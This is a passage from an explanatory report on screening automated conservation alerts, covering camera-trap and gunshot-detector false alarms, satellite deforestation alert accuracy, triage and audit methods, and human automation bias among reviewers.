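Raising the classifier's sensitivity would barely help the operator. Even if it caught all five intruders, only 2.4% of alerts would be real. For half the alerts to be real, the classifier would have to wrongly flag only about one in 2,100 harmless triggers, down from one in 50.

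The formula also implies that precision falls when a park deters poachers. If patrols deter half of them and nothing else changes, precision drops from 2.3% to 1.2%. The operator sees as many pictures of grass as before but half as many intruders, and might reasonably conclude that the cameras have got worse.

Stefan Axelsson made the base-rate argument about intrusion detection, the software that monitors computer networks for attacks. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, credit him with showing that even very accurate classifiers produce too many false alarms when attacks are rare. They also cite measurements from one large security centre where only about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a real attack, a far lower rate than the park's one in 43.

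A second look can raise precision a great deal. In the park, an alert multiplies the odds of an intruder by s/f, or 47.5, which raises them from 1:1,999 to about 1:42. If a second picture, with independent errors, is also labelled "person", the odds rise by another factor of 47.5 and precision becomes 53%. A third such picture raises it to 98%. However, requiring all three labels lowers sensitivity to 86%, because the classifier has to recognise the intruder every time.

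Independent detections are hard to get quickly. A classifier that misclassifies swaying grass in one picture will probably do so again in others taken within the same second. Pictures from different cameras would be much better evidence, but they take longer to collect because a poacher has to walk from one camera to the next. People monitoring forest clearings by satellite can wait for more images to become more certain, because a clearing stays where it is. If park staff wait until they are as certain about a poacher, he may already have left.

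### Microphones that never switch off

A gunshot detector that listens continuously gives its classifier many more chances to be wrong than a camera trap does, because a camera trap's classifier has no images to process for most of the night.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the software cuts the sound into four-second clips. One microphone then produces 21,600 clips a day. If the software mistakes one harmless clip in 1,000 for a gunshot, perhaps because a branch cracks, each microphone raises about 22 false alarms a day. Twenty microphones raise 432, far more than the park operator could review even if she had no cameras. To limit the whole network to one false alarm a day, the software could make only one mistake in 432,000 clips.

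An ordinary test cannot establish that a detector's false alarm rate is very low. Even if the detector raised no false alarms on 3,000 harmless clips, its true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, by the usual 95% standard. A park choosing a detector should therefore ask how many false alarms each microphone raises per day in continuous recordings from a similar forest, including during storms. Percentages from selected clips don't give that rate. Where some hunting is legal, many correctly detected gunshots will also be irrelevant alerts.

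The same caution applies to a camera that filters pictures on the device. In the example, the filter removes 98% of the harmless pictures, and a manufacturer could truthfully advertise that figure, but the operator would still get 42 false alarms for every intruder.

### How accurate the forest alerts are

Forest clearing is also rare. Clearing for farms and mines in 2024 covered 419,000 hectares, about 0.13% of Brazil's humid primary forest, so a thousand random points would land on only one or two clearings. Researchers therefore use a stratified sample, checking many points inside the flagged area, some just outside it and some in the rest of the forest. They then weight each point by the area it represents. They report precision as "user's accuracy" and sensitivity as "producer's accuracy", usually measured by area rather than by number of clearings.

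The University of Maryland team that built GLAD tested it in Peru on 1,300 samples, emphasizing places where errors were most likely. *GLAD near-real time forest alerts* (Hansen, Pickens and colleagues, 2018) reports a precision of 86.5% and a sensitivity of 67%. Excluding pixels on the edges of clearings and alerts based on only one image raises precision to 99%. A reviewer should be wary of the higher figure, because alerts for clearings still in progress are often based on only one image.

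GLAD confirms an alert if one of the next four Landsat images also shows the loss, and otherwise deletes it after six months. According to Weisse and Pickens, GLAD never confirmed 65% of the alerts it first raised in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2017. They attribute this to cloud cover as well as false alarms, so the remaining 35% is not a measure of precision. They also advise most users to include unconfirmed alerts, because waiting for confirmation can make action pointless.

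RADD triggers an alert when a single radar image indicates that a pixel is more than 75% likely to be bare of forest. Each later image raises or lowers the probability of disturbance. RADD publishes an unconfirmed alert if the probability exceeds 85%, and confirms it if the probability passes 97.5% within 90 days. Reiche, Mullissa and colleagues, who developed the system, found in *Forest disturbance alerts for the Congo Basin using Sentinel-1* (2021) that 74% of pixels in the interior of clearings were confirmed within 24 days. About 62% of unconfirmed alerts were eventually confirmed, though this estimate comes from four map squares and has a standard error of 28 percentage points.

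For the confirmed alerts, the researchers compared 1,100 points with monthly satellite pictures sharp enough to show objects a few metres across. They accepted 488 of the 500 points inside alerts as correct, a precision of 97.6%. That figure is generous because it includes 46 points where the forest had gone before 2019 and 24 undecided points on the edges of clearings. At least 418 points, or 84%, were clear cases of new disturbance. The old clearings were counted because the map of standing forest had missed them. This was mostly a start-up problem, limited to the system's first months in each region according to Wageningen University's *RADD Forest Disturbance Alert*.

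Of the 12 errors that Reiche and colleagues did count, seven were in swamps and savannahs that the starting map wrongly showed as forest, and two were in forest that floods seasonally. Better maps and sensors should eliminate many of these. Their estimate of sensitivity, 95% for clearings of at least 0.2 hectares, is much less certain. Its standard error is 26 percentage points, probably because each missed clearing in the sample represents a very large area of apparently untouched forest.

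A system with high precision can still produce many false alarms. RADD mapped 4.07 million disturbances in the Congo Basin in 18 months. If 2.4% of them were false, that would be about 180 false alarms a day. This is a rough estimate because the test measured pixels, not whole clearings. The other 7,300 a day would be real disturbances, but RADD does not distinguish logging from landslides or rivers that change course.

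Doblas Prieto, Lima and colleagues (2023), in *Inter-comparison of optical and SAR-based forest disturbance warning systems in the Amazon*, tested several systems for 2020 at the same 1,644 points in four parts of the Amazon basin. Several of the researchers had helped develop the radar systems, but the colleague who labelled the points had not. RADD's precision was 98.5% by area. GLAD-S2, the version of GLAD that uses Sentinel-2, had no false alarms.

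GLAD-S2's perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team chose its sample points from the maps of three radar systems. A GLAD-S2 false alarm that none of the radar systems shared could appear only among the points in supposedly intact forest, where about a thousand points represented nearly all of the 137,000 km² study area.

| System | Place and period | Precision | Sensitivity | Who measured it |
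|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLAD, all alerts | Peru | 86.5% | 67% | Its developers |
| RADD, confirmed alerts | Congo Basin, 2019 | 97.6% | 95%, for at least 0.2 ha | Its developers |
| RADD | Four Amazon areas, 2020 | 98.5% | 85% | A team that included one of its developers |
| GLAD-S2 | Four Amazon areas, 2020 | 100% | 79% | Developers of rival systems |

In humid forest, after a wait of some weeks, nearly all confirmed alerts correspond to real tree loss. Missed clearings are a larger error than false alarms. These figures don't suggest that false alarms are the main burden on someone who reviews confirmed forest alerts, though they may well be more common in dry forest, as users in Peru complained.

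Human checking does not recover missed clearings, because MapBiomas analysts review only those that a detector has flagged. Potapov and colleagues, who worked with the MapBiomas team, found that MapBiomas's hand-checked map was the most precise of the three annual products they compared. But it covered only 64% of the deforested area in primary forest in 2023 and 65% in 2024. MapBiomas's enforcement figures have the same gap, since they describe only the clearing it found.

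### Missing pixels on purpose

GLAD's low sensitivity is partly deliberate. Weisse and Pickens explain that its designers thought it more important to limit false alarms than to catch every disturbed pixel. Most deforestation occurs in patches, so a few flagged pixels should be enough to prompt someone to look.

The argument works well for large clearings. A GLAD pixel covers 0.09 hectares. If the system has a 33% chance of missing each pixel, and the misses are independent, it overlooks a four-pixel clearing only about 1% of the time and almost never overlooks a ten-pixel clearing, which is slightly less than a hectare.

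Misses are not independent, because cloud hides a whole clearing at once and some kinds of clearing are harder to recognise than others. Doblas Prieto and colleagues found that GLAD-S2's cloud filter misclassifies the bright bare ground of open-pit mines as cloud, so the system misses pixels in the same areas where illegal miners are at work.

The same comparison directly tests the effect of cautious settings. INPE designed its radar system for field teams and aimed to keep false alarms low. With its original settings, which ignore clearings below one hectare, the system raised no false alarms in the sample and found 42% of the deforested area. With settings like those of RADD, including a minimum size of a tenth of a hectare, it found 78% of the deforested area, while precision fell to 98.4%. In clearings smaller than a quarter of a hectare, it caught 60% of the sample points, up from 3%.

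INPE had a reason for the original settings, although those numbers make them look far too cautious. Each flagged patch takes a reviewer's time even when the clearing is real, and precision does not measure that time. The looser settings increased the flagged area from 118 to 314 km², much of it presumably in small patches. A team that can visit five sites in a day may get no more use from a long list of real clearings than from a short one. But the cautious settings would be almost worthless to a park ranger whose forest is disappearing a quarter of a hectare at a time.

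### What 94.5% accuracy means

Ibama relies on PRODES, INPE's annual map, to place remote embargoes, which can cause a farmer to lose access to credit. In the technical note that the Ministério do Meio Ambiente e Mudança do Clima sent to the Senate, Ibama defends the practice by citing an overall accuracy of 94.5%, from a study of Mato Grosso in 2014. Overall accuracy is the share of all cases, cleared and uncleared, that the map classifies correctly.

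When an event is rare, overall accuracy is a very poor guide to precision. If 0.13% of a forest is cleared in a year, a map that shows no clearing is 99.87% accurate. If all the errors on a map with 94.5% accuracy were false alarms, the map would show every clearing, but its precision would be about 2%. The park's classifier has an overall accuracy of 98%, but 42 of every 43 alerts it sends are wrong.

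JJ-FAST, a radar system from Japan's space agency, shows the same gap in real data. In the Amazon comparison, its overall accuracy works out at more than 99%, but only 30.5% of the area it flagged was correct. A system that never raised an alert would have had slightly higher overall accuracy. The 30.5% figure is uncertain, because the estimated area of false alerts behind it is about what a single sample point in distant forest would represent. If the sample had missed that point, JJ-FAST's precision would have looked excellent.

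The meaning of the 94.5% figure depends on how much cleared land the Mato Grosso sample contained, but this does not mean that PRODES is imprecise. Ibama also cites a separate analysis with an omission error of 7% and an inclusion error of 1.5%. In the usual sense of those terms, PRODES finds 93% of the clearing, and 98.5% of what it marks is correct. Ibama would have a stronger case if it led with these figures, though, like the 94.5%, they don't show whether the clearing was lawful.

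An error of 1.5% is small for a map but matters to the landowners affected. If it held for the 57,800 hectares that Ibama embargoed remotely in the year to July 2025, about 870 of those hectares would never have been cleared. A reviewer who compares images from several dates before the embargo might find them.

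## Triage: choosing which alerts a person sees

A reviewer can compare images from several dates only for the alerts that reach her. Triage means deciding which alerts a person sees and in what order. It consists of four operations, and a serious event can be missed in any of them.

| Operation | What it does | How a serious event gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Drops alerts that fail a fixed test, such as a minimum size | The event falls just short of the test |
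| Grouping | Joins alerts about the same event, so that a person judges them once | A small illegal clearing disappears into a large legal one |
| Ranking | Puts the remaining alerts in order | The reviewer runs out of time before reaching it |
| Waiting for confirmation | Holds an alert back until more evidence arrives | The evidence comes too late to act on |

An agency with no triage policy still does triage. If its reviewers open alerts in order of arrival, it ranks them by age.

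### From millions of alerts to ten stories

Global Forest Watch built a system called Places to Watch for journalists and activists who follow forests across whole continents. As Weisse, Petersen and colleagues explain in *Places to Watch* (2017), the original software divided the tropics into squares 10 kilometres across and counted the GLAD alerts in each square over the past 30 days. GLAD treats every 30-metre pixel as a separate alert, so the monthly total runs into the millions. The software then multiplied each square's count by a concern score:

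concern score = (P + S)/2 + I

P is the share of the square inside any protected area, S is the share under strict protection, and I is the share covered by intact forest landscapes, which are unbroken areas of at least 500 km² with no visible sign of significant human alteration. The highest possible score is 2.

The software selected the top ten squares in each of three regions: South America, Central Africa and Southeast Asia. Staff then examined all 30 using sharper images, news reports and information from local groups, and chose about ten to publish. They could leave out natural losses, false alarms and places with the same story as an earlier month.

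Suppose a square has 1,000 alerts, a national park covers half of it and intact forest covers three tenths. Its concern score is 0.8, so its index is 800. In a test run for February 2017, that index would have put the square in the top ten for Central Africa, where the lowest index on the list was 352, but not for Southeast Asia, where the lowest was 1,347. The regional quotas stop one region from filling the list, but they also mean that staff read about some clearings in Africa and not about larger ones in Asia.

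Weisse and colleagues acknowledge that the index can miss some clearing. It counts only the last month's alerts, so slow, steady clearing may never reach the top ten. At February's cut-off, a fully intact but unprotected square in Southeast Asia could have lost 100 hectares every month, or 1,200 hectares a year, without making the list. New logging roads often cover too few pixels to qualify, even though they open remote forest to further clearing. A large clearing that straddles two squares may also leave both below the cut-off.

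The 2024 revision fixed the last problem. *Update log* (Berger and Carter, 2024) describes squares 5 kilometres across that overlap by half, so a cluster of alerts on the edge of one square falls well inside another. Brazil now has its own ten places, because its fires often used to fill South America's entire quota. The software now usually selects 70 places for staff to examine, up from 30.

The revision also replaced the concern score with a filter. According to the World Resources Institute's *Places to Watch*, the software now counts only alerts inside protected areas that also contain primary or intact forest. The 2017 version included alerts just outside park boundaries, because clearing there can do nearly as much ecological damage as clearing inside. The filter excludes those alerts and any in intact forest without legal protection. This may suit journalists, who want a clear story,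 but an agency responsible for unprotected forest would need a different list.

### Checking and redrawing each alert

Analysts at MapBiomas examine individual alerts, not just the places with the most alerts. The alerts come from about ten detection systems, and software first removes any clearing that the project has already published. Teams of analysts, one for each biome, then compare the remaining alerts with monthly satellite pictures sharp enough to show objects about four metres across. When they reject an alert, they record the reason, such as a plantation harvest or a seasonal change in vegetation.

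When analysts accept an alert, they choose one image from before the clearing and one from after, and mark samples of cleared and uncleared land. An algorithm uses the samples to redraw the outline of the clearing, and a supervisor checks the result. MapBiomas overlays the new outline on property boundaries, permits and embargoes, so an inaccurate one could implicate a neighbour. The process takes 30 to 90 days from the first detection. MapBiomas suggests that agencies planning to catch people in the act work directly from the original detection systems.

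MapBiomas does not check every alert. It uses DETER's deforestation alerts but not its alerts for logging, fire and other degradation. Another source, SAD Cerrado, covers the savannah south and east of the Amazon and produces a very large number of alerts. MapBiomas checked all of these in the first half of 2023, but from July it checked only those above 10 hectares. Some smaller clearings still reach an analyst through DETER's version for the same savannah, which reports clearings from one hectare.

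The 10-hectare limit could have contributed to the fall in published alerts since 2023, because a stricter filter lowers the count even if clearing does not decline. It is probably not the main explanation, because removing small clearings should reduce the number of alerts more than the cleared area. Between 2023 and 2024, the area fell by 33% and the number of alerts by only 27%.

Mistakes are easier to find in the analysts' rejections than in the size limit's exclusions. A supervisor can look up a rejected alert, read the reason and disagree with it. But a nine-hectare clearing is excluded for its size alone, so there is no reason specific to that clearing for a supervisor to review.

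### Waiting for a second satellite

Global Forest Watch gives its integrated alerts the highest confidence level when two or more detection systems find a change in the same pixel within 180 days. Berger and colleagues report that, in the Amazon basin in 2021, combining three systems alerted users to forest loss an average of nine days earlier than any one system alone.

Those nine days apply to the first detection, before a second system has confirmed it. A user who waits for confirmation gets fewer false alarms but loses some or all of the nine days.

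Berger and colleagues argue that agreement between two systems effectively eliminates false alarms, because systems with different data and algorithms rarely make the same mistake. This is convincing when one system uses radar and the other optical images, but less so for GLAD and DIST-ALERT. Both draw on Landsat and Sentinel-2, so one badly masked cloud could cause a false alarm in both.

Showing reviewers only alerts at the highest level would also create a geographical bias. Outside tropical forests, DIST-ALERT is the only system in the layer, so no alert there can reach that level.

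Automatic confirmation of an alert can take months. *A Two-Stage Cascade for Near-Real-Time Forest Anomaly Detection* (2026) cites a method that combined Landsat, Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 to reach a sensitivity of up to 91.6%, with a lag of about 100 days. *Beyond Alerts* (Rocha, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) gives 150 days as the longest confirmation time for automated systems. DETER's interpreters cover the whole Brazilian Amazon every five days, and INPE audits and publishes their alerts within ten days. The software has to wait for later images to repeat the signal, while a trained person can often recognise a clearing by its shape in a single image. Replacing human review with automatic confirmation can therefore delay an alert.

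### Group first, then filter

Rocha and colleagues, most of whom work at INPE, compared DETER with automated systems across the Brazilian Amazon from 2020 to 2024. The systems largely agreed about clear-cutting but disagreed strongly about selective logging, in which crews take only the valuable trees. In one logged area, the automated systems first detected tracks in 2020 and 2021, then felling along lines beside them, and then more felling further up in 2023 and 2024. DETER's interpreters drew a few large outlines around the area, while the software produced small, scattered alerts on many dates.

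Rocha and colleagues warn that an agency can mistake small forest gaps for noise, or drop them because each is below its minimum size. Suppose a crew cuts 40 gaps of a tenth of a hectare over four years. A one-hectare filter discards all 40, and the reviewer never learns that anyone logged there. If the software groups the gaps first, they add up to four hectares and pass the same filter. The area of thinned forest around the gaps may be far larger than four hectares.

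The software has to group alerts by time as well as location to catch this kind of logging, but waiting for a clear pattern gives the crew more time to log. Rocha and colleagues propose tracking each cluster of alerts from image to image as it grows, so that the software can detect the pattern before it is complete. They have not yet built such a system.

### Sorting alerts by cause

Reviewers would see far fewer irrelevant alerts if software could tell human causes, such as mining, from natural ones, such as landslides. In October 2025, Global Forest Watch released a dataset that labels alerts by cause in the Amazon, the Congo Basin and Indonesia. *See What's Driving Deforestation Alerts for the First Time* (Carter, Berger and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, which assigns integrated alerts to 11 classes of natural and human causes using radar and optical images taken after the trees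 fell. The first release covered alerts from 2022 to 2024. In the monthly version, the model labels an alert within 31 days and can revise the label up to three times, because logging roads are easiest to recognise soon after the damage, while mines and farms take longer to become recognisable. The platform, now called Global Nature Watch, presents the labels as an aid to follow-up.

The release announcement gives no accuracy figure for individual classes. The best available guide is a test of the model's forerunner by Slagter, Reiche and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring direct drivers of small-scale tropical forest disturbance in near real-time*. They trained a neural network on 12,016 patches of RADD alerts in Suriname, the Republic of the Congo and the Democratic Republic of the Congo to classify disturbances as small farms, roads, selective logging, mining or "other". The best version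 was 89.7% accurate. Its average score across the five classes, which combines precision and sensitivity and weights rare and common classes equally, was lower, at 0.861. The network was most accurate on small farms and less reliable at distinguishing roads, logging and mining from one another.

Faster labels are less accurate here too. The 89.7% figure came from images collected over the six months after each alert, and a label produced within 31 days is based on much less evidence. The newer model also has to distinguish more classes, although its training data cover more regions.

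The model's most common errors include confusing farming with mining, which often occur side by side. Sarah Carter of Global Forest Watch told Mongabay that users might travel to a site expecting illegal mining and find permitted farming, and the labels are supposed to prevent such trips. Grouping can add to the problem because the software usually labels a whole patch with its dominant cause, so a small mine at the edge of a large new field may be labeled "agriculture".

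The software labels an alert only when the model's confidence exceeds 0.75. This is sensible as long as reviewers do not treat unlabelled alerts as unimportant. If they sort the list by cause and start with mining, the unlabelled alerts end up at the bottom, even though a person's judgement would add most to those.

### Why the likeliest alert can come last

Many alert lists put the most certain alerts first. That order is right only if every alert involves the same preventable harm and takes the same time to review. Otherwise, a reviewer does better to rank alerts by the harm she can expect to prevent for each minute she spends:

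value per minute = p × h / t

Here p is the probability that the alert shows a real, unlawful event, h is the harm that acting on such an event would still prevent, and t is the review time in minutes. An invented list of three alerts shows the difference, with h measured in hectares of forest saved.

| Alert | Probability | Hectares saved if real | Minutes to review | Expected hectares saved per minute |
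|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished two-hectare clearing beside a farm | 98% | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Clearing still under way | 70% | 20 | 10 | 1.4 |
| Faint line that may be a new road into intact forest | 30% | 100 | 15 | 2.0 |

The most probable alert comes last. If the reviewer has only 15 minutes and starts with the most probable alerts, she can finish the first two and expect to save about 15 hectares. If she spends them on the possible road instead, she can expect to save 30 hectares, although she will probably find nothing.

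The ranking depends on numbers that nobody knows well. If the chance of a real road were 20% instead of 30%, the clearing under way would move to the top. The harm column also reflects a value judgement, because it counts hectares and leaves out rare species and the people who live in the forest. Places to Watch favours protected areas, which is the same kind of judgement. A formula at least lets other people see these judgements and dispute them.

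The formula also assumes that the reviewer's time is the limit. If patrols are scarcer than reviewing time, the last column should show hectares saved per patrol-hour, and a site two days' drive away would drop down the list even if its alerts were quick to review.

For poaching alerts, h can fall to almost nothing within an hour. At 12,500 triggers a day, the park operator who worked in order of arrival eventually decided nearly all her alerts too late. If she worked at the same speed but always opened the newest alert, she would no longer spend her time on people who had already left. Under the same assumptions, she would decide about four in five alerts within half an hour and never reach about 6%.

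### Predicting where poachers will go

A picture from a camera on a known poaching route deserves more attention than the same picture from a place where poaching is rare. PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security), developed by computer scientist Milind Tambe's research group, estimates where poaching is likely and ranks places for patrols to visit. A control room could use the same estimates to rank alerts.

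PAWS divides a park into squares, typically one kilometre across. For each square and period, it combines features such as slope, animal density and distance to roads, rivers and villages with patrol records of how far rangers walked and whether they found snares or other signs of poaching. A machine-learning model learns which combinations preceded a find and estimates the chance that a future patrol would find something in each square. Planning software can turn those estimates into patrol routes. Rangers have tested the predictions in the field.

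Patrol records are seriously biased because rangers can find snares only where they go. Suppose poachers set snares in each of two squares one week in five, and rangers who visit in such a week find them half the time. If rangers visit the first square 50 times a year and the second five times, they can expect five finds a year in the first and 0.5 in the second. A model that only counts finds would rate the first square ten times as dangerous, and a manager who followed it would send even more patrols there.

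Dividing finds by visits corrects the average but leaves too little evidence about the second square. There is a 59% chance that all five visits find nothing, even though poachers are just as active there. Patrols can also distort the record in the other direction if poachers notice them and move somewhere with fewer patrols.

Later versions of PAWS treat a found snare as stronger evidence than a short patrol that finds nothing, because a short patrol can miss snares. The software trains several models, each of which leaves out visits that found nothing and fell below a certain level of patrol effort. This makes better use of weak records, but the software still has to extrapolate from similar squares to those that nobody has visited. A park can learn whether these predictions are right only by sending some patrols to places that the software does not recommend.

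### Clearings too small to check

The simplest filter is a minimum alert size, but offenders can learn the limit. Slagter and colleagues' figures for RADD alerts from 2020 and 2021 show how much this filter would discard at different limits.

| Region | Alerts under 0.25 ha | Their share of flagged area | Alerts under 1 ha | Their share of flagged area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suriname | 40% | 9% | 85% | 36% |
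| Republic of the Congo, four northern provinces | 41% | 12% | 89% | 50% |
| Ituri, Democratic Republic of the Congo | 35% | 7% | 79% | 34% |

A minimum alert size of a quarter of a hectare seems worthwhile, since it removes more than a third of the alerts but at most an eighth of the flagged area. A one-hectare minimum removes about four fifths or more of the alerts, but in the Congolese provinces it also removes half of the flagged area.

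DETER's first images, in 2004, were too coarse to reliably show clearings under 25 hectares. Over the following years, large clearings in the Brazilian Amazon became much rarer, and small ones made up a growing share of the total. PRODES, which records Amazon clearings as small as 6.25 hectares, showed this change, so DETER's coarse images can't fully explain it. The change fits the theory that landowners cut smaller patches to avoid detection.

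But the average would also have fallen if enforcement had worked on the largest offenders, even if nobody knew DETER's limit or tried to evade it. If ranchers stopped clearing 500 hectares at a time, the five-hectare clearings that smallholders had always made would become a larger share of the total. Brazil also restricted farm credit in the Amazon in 2008, and soy traders had agreed in 2006 to stop buying soy from newly cleared forest there. Both measures probably affected commercial farms more than families growing their own food, so they could have lowered the average in the same way.

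A cluster of clearings just below 25 hectares would be better evidence of evasion, especially if the cluster moved when DETER's limit did. That limit is now 6.25 hectares in the Amazon, so landowners who had been cutting 20-hectare patches to stay under the old one would have had to cut even smaller patches to keep avoiding detection. Following the same properties over time would also help distinguish people who cut smaller patches from people who stopped.

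MapBiomas's more recent figures show no steady decline in the average cleared area per alert. It was 21.7 hectares in 2019 and 21.3 in 2025, with a low of 16.6 in 2020 and a high of 26.4 in 2022. Enforcement reached far more of the cleared land by the end of that period. The lack of a steady decline is only weak evidence against evasion, because MapBiomas changed its mix of detectors during those years and a few huge clearings can hide a shift among the small ones.

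A size limit can fail even when loggers are not trying to evade it. The selective logging that Rocha and colleagues describe produces small alerts because of how loggers work.

### Checking the discards

The main objection to triage is that its mistakes go unnoticed. A patrol sent out on a false alert comes back and complains, but nobody complains about an alert that the filter wrongly dropped. The manager sees a shorter list with a higher share of real events, so a bad filter can look the same as a good one.

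An agency can test a filter by giving a reviewer a random sample of the alerts it dropped. Suppose she examines 300 and finds no serious event. If the true share of serious events among the discards is r, the chance of that result is

(1 − r)^300

If r were 1%, the chance of no finds in 300 reviews would be 4.9%. If there are no finds, the agency can therefore be 95% confident that the true share is below about 1%. For any sample with no finds, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the sample size. At five minutes each, the 300 reviews would take 25 hours, or about half an hour a week over a year.

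Reviewing a sample of 300 discarded alerts takes little effort, but if none is serious, the upper limit on the rate of serious events among all discarded alerts is still about 1%. If the agency discards 100,000 alerts a year, that result is compatible with almost 1,000 missed serious events. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 reviews. If the reviewer did find one serious event among the 300, the limit would rise to about 1.6%, and the case itself might show what was wrong with the filter.

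The calculation holds only if the sample is random and the reviewer recognises every serious event in it. If she overlooks one in five, a sample in which she finds none puts the limit at about 1.2% instead of 1%. She also needs permit records, and the agency has to keep the rejected alerts, because the audit is impossible if a camera deletes rejected pictures to save memory.

An auditor can learn more in the same hours by oversampling the discarded alerts most likely to be mistakes, such as those just below the size limit or just outside a park, and then weighting the results to represent all discards. The sample should still include a few alerts from the rest of the discards, in case the auditor's assumptions about where mistakes occur repeat an error built into the filter.

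Random audits work badly when serious events are extremely rare. The park's classifier discards about 9,800 triggers a day and misses one intruder every four days, so someone would have to check about 39,000 discarded pictures to expect to find one. A sample of 300 would almost certainly contain no intruders, and the resulting upper limit of 1% on the share of discarded pictures showing an intruder would allow for 98 missed intruders a day, far too many to be a useful limit in a park with five.

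The park could send rangers past the cameras instead and count how often the software flags them. If it flags all of 59 independent test walks, the park can be 95% confident that the software misses fewer than 5% of people under those conditions. The tests should include walks at night and in the rain, since a ranger in the middle of a trail at noon is much easier to recognise than a poacher at dusk.

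## Automation bias and the habit of dismissing alerts

A test walk can show that the software flags a person at dusk, but the operator may still dismiss the picture. She may also make the opposite mistake and send a patrol after a shape she would never have taken for a man without the label "person" on the screen. People who worry about overloaded reviewers complain both that reviewers approve whatever the software sends them and that they dismiss it, but it isn't obvious how the same overload could cause both.

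### Following an alert, and following silence

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's alerts, or the absence of alerts, instead of checking for oneself. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong alert, as when an analyst embargoes land because of a wrong outline even though the images on her desk show standing forest. In an omission error, a person fails to respond to an event because no alert came, as when a ranger hears a shot but keeps walking because the gunshot detector sent no alert.

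*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots did so, although cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. A quarter of pilots using a traditional checklist made the same mistake, so the automation accounts for 50 percentage points of the 75% error rate.

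Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only if the person had access to evidence against the system. By that standard, the operator usually isn't showing automation bias when the park's classifier misses an intruder, because she has no other information about a trail whose camera sent nothing. They also separate weak bias, where a person doesn't look at the contrary evidence, from strong bias, where she sees it and follows the system anyway. An analyst shows weak bias if she skips the permit search, and strong bias if she finds a valid permit but still imposes the embargo because the alert ranks high on her list.

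They add that errors caused by an unreasonable workload may not count as automation bias. A reviewer with thirty seconds for each alert cannot search a permit database, and training her to be more sceptical won't give her the time. This is fair when assigning blame, but it makes automation bias awkward to measure in a busy office, because the same careless click would count as bias if she had five minutes for each alert and might not if she had thirty seconds.

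### Similar failures with different causes

Several other failures look much the same from outside because they also end with no patrol responding to an intruder in the park, or with a patrol responding to a false alarm.

| Failure | What happens | How it might look in the park |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | A person follows the system's output or silence instead of checking | The operator sends a patrol after a shape labelled "person" without enlarging the picture |
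| Complacency | A person checks a trusted system too rarely | Nobody notices for a week that a camera has stopped transmitting |
| Alert fatigue | Attention and response decline as alerts pile up | The operator studies each picture in January and barely glances at them by June |
| "Cry wolf" effect | False alarms teach a person to distrust alerts | She assumes that the next alert from the meadow camera shows grass |
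| Low-prevalence effect | A person overlooks a target because it rarely appears | She looks at the picture and doesn't see the man behind the tree |

Complacency concerns how often someone monitors a system, and *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* links it to highly reliable systems. Researchers disagree about whether it differs fundamentally from automation bias. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, uses the two terms interchangeably.

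*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers usually set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible, so most alarms are false. Operators then trust the alarms less and respond more slowly or not at all, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect. Alert fatigue often accompanies this distrust, but if a park halved its alerts and kept the same share of false ones, the fatigue should ease while the distrust remained.

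The low-prevalence effect occurs even without a detector. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), where people looked for tools among overlapping objects, much as a baggage screener does. They missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when one display in a hundred did. Real intruders make up 2.3% of the park's alerts, close to the rare end of that range, although a man on a trail is probably easier to see than a tool in a heap. If the operator overlooked a fifth of the intruders on her screen, the combined sensitivity of the camera and operator would be 0.95 × 0.8, or 76%.

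Alert fatigue is the least well measured of these failures, although hospitals have complained about it for years. Ray, Wilson and colleagues, in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026), examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts to doctors. Only one review stated how to tell whether fatigue was present, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. Many others reported how often doctors overrode alerts, but overriding most alerts can be correct, as it is for the park operator, who should dismiss about 200 of her 205 daily alerts.

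Ray and colleagues suggest checking whether people override all types of alert at similar rates. An operator who dismisses pictures from a known poaching route as readily as pictures from the meadow has probably stopped distinguishing between them, while one who dismisses only the meadow pictures has learned that those alerts rarely matter. For routine measurement, they recommend tracking the rate of appropriate responses and treating a significant, sustained fall from an established baseline as fatigue. This requires knowing which responses were appropriate, and a park seldom knows that when nobody followed up the alert.

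### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer distinguished two responses to an alarm system that the word "trust" covers. Compliance is the tendency to respond when an alarm sounds. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* defines reliance as the tendency to accept the absence of an alarm as a true reflection of the world. An observer can count both behaviours without guessing at the operator's attitude.

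Operators make commission errors when they comply too readily with alerts, and omission errors when they rely too much on the system to alert them. In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance, while missed events should reduce reliance. After many false alarms, an operator could therefore ignore the alerts she gets and still assume that the park is empty when none appear.

In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested whether the two responses are independent. Thirty-two students did a tracking task while an imperfect aid helped them monitor a system for failures. An aid prone to misses seemed to affect only reliance. An aid prone to false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and it did more harm to overall performance. This suggests that a gunshot detector that goes off whenever a branch cracks might lead rangers to doubt its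 silence as well as its alarms. They could then listen more carefully themselves, but that would take attention from their other work. A control-room operator who doubts the silence of 100 cameras can do very little to check for what they missed.

### How overload could cause both errors

A reviewer under pressure can save effort by giving every alert the same answer. Her share of correct answers then depends only on the alerts' precision. At the park, an operator who dismisses every alert is right 97.7% of the time. In the Congo Basin, an analyst who accepts every confirmed RADD alert as real tree loss is right about 97.6% of the time, by the developers' figure. Both would look highly accurate in a monthly summary despite providing no oversight.

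This suggests that people under load fall back on a learned habit, approving alerts if most past ones were correct and dismissing them if most were false, which would resolve the contradiction.

What the system does by default with unanswered alerts should also matter. An exhausted reviewer who stops responding has in effect approved every remaining alert if the system acts on them, and dismissed them all if it doesn't.

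| | The alert lapses unless the reviewer acts | Action follows unless the reviewer objects |
|---|---|---|
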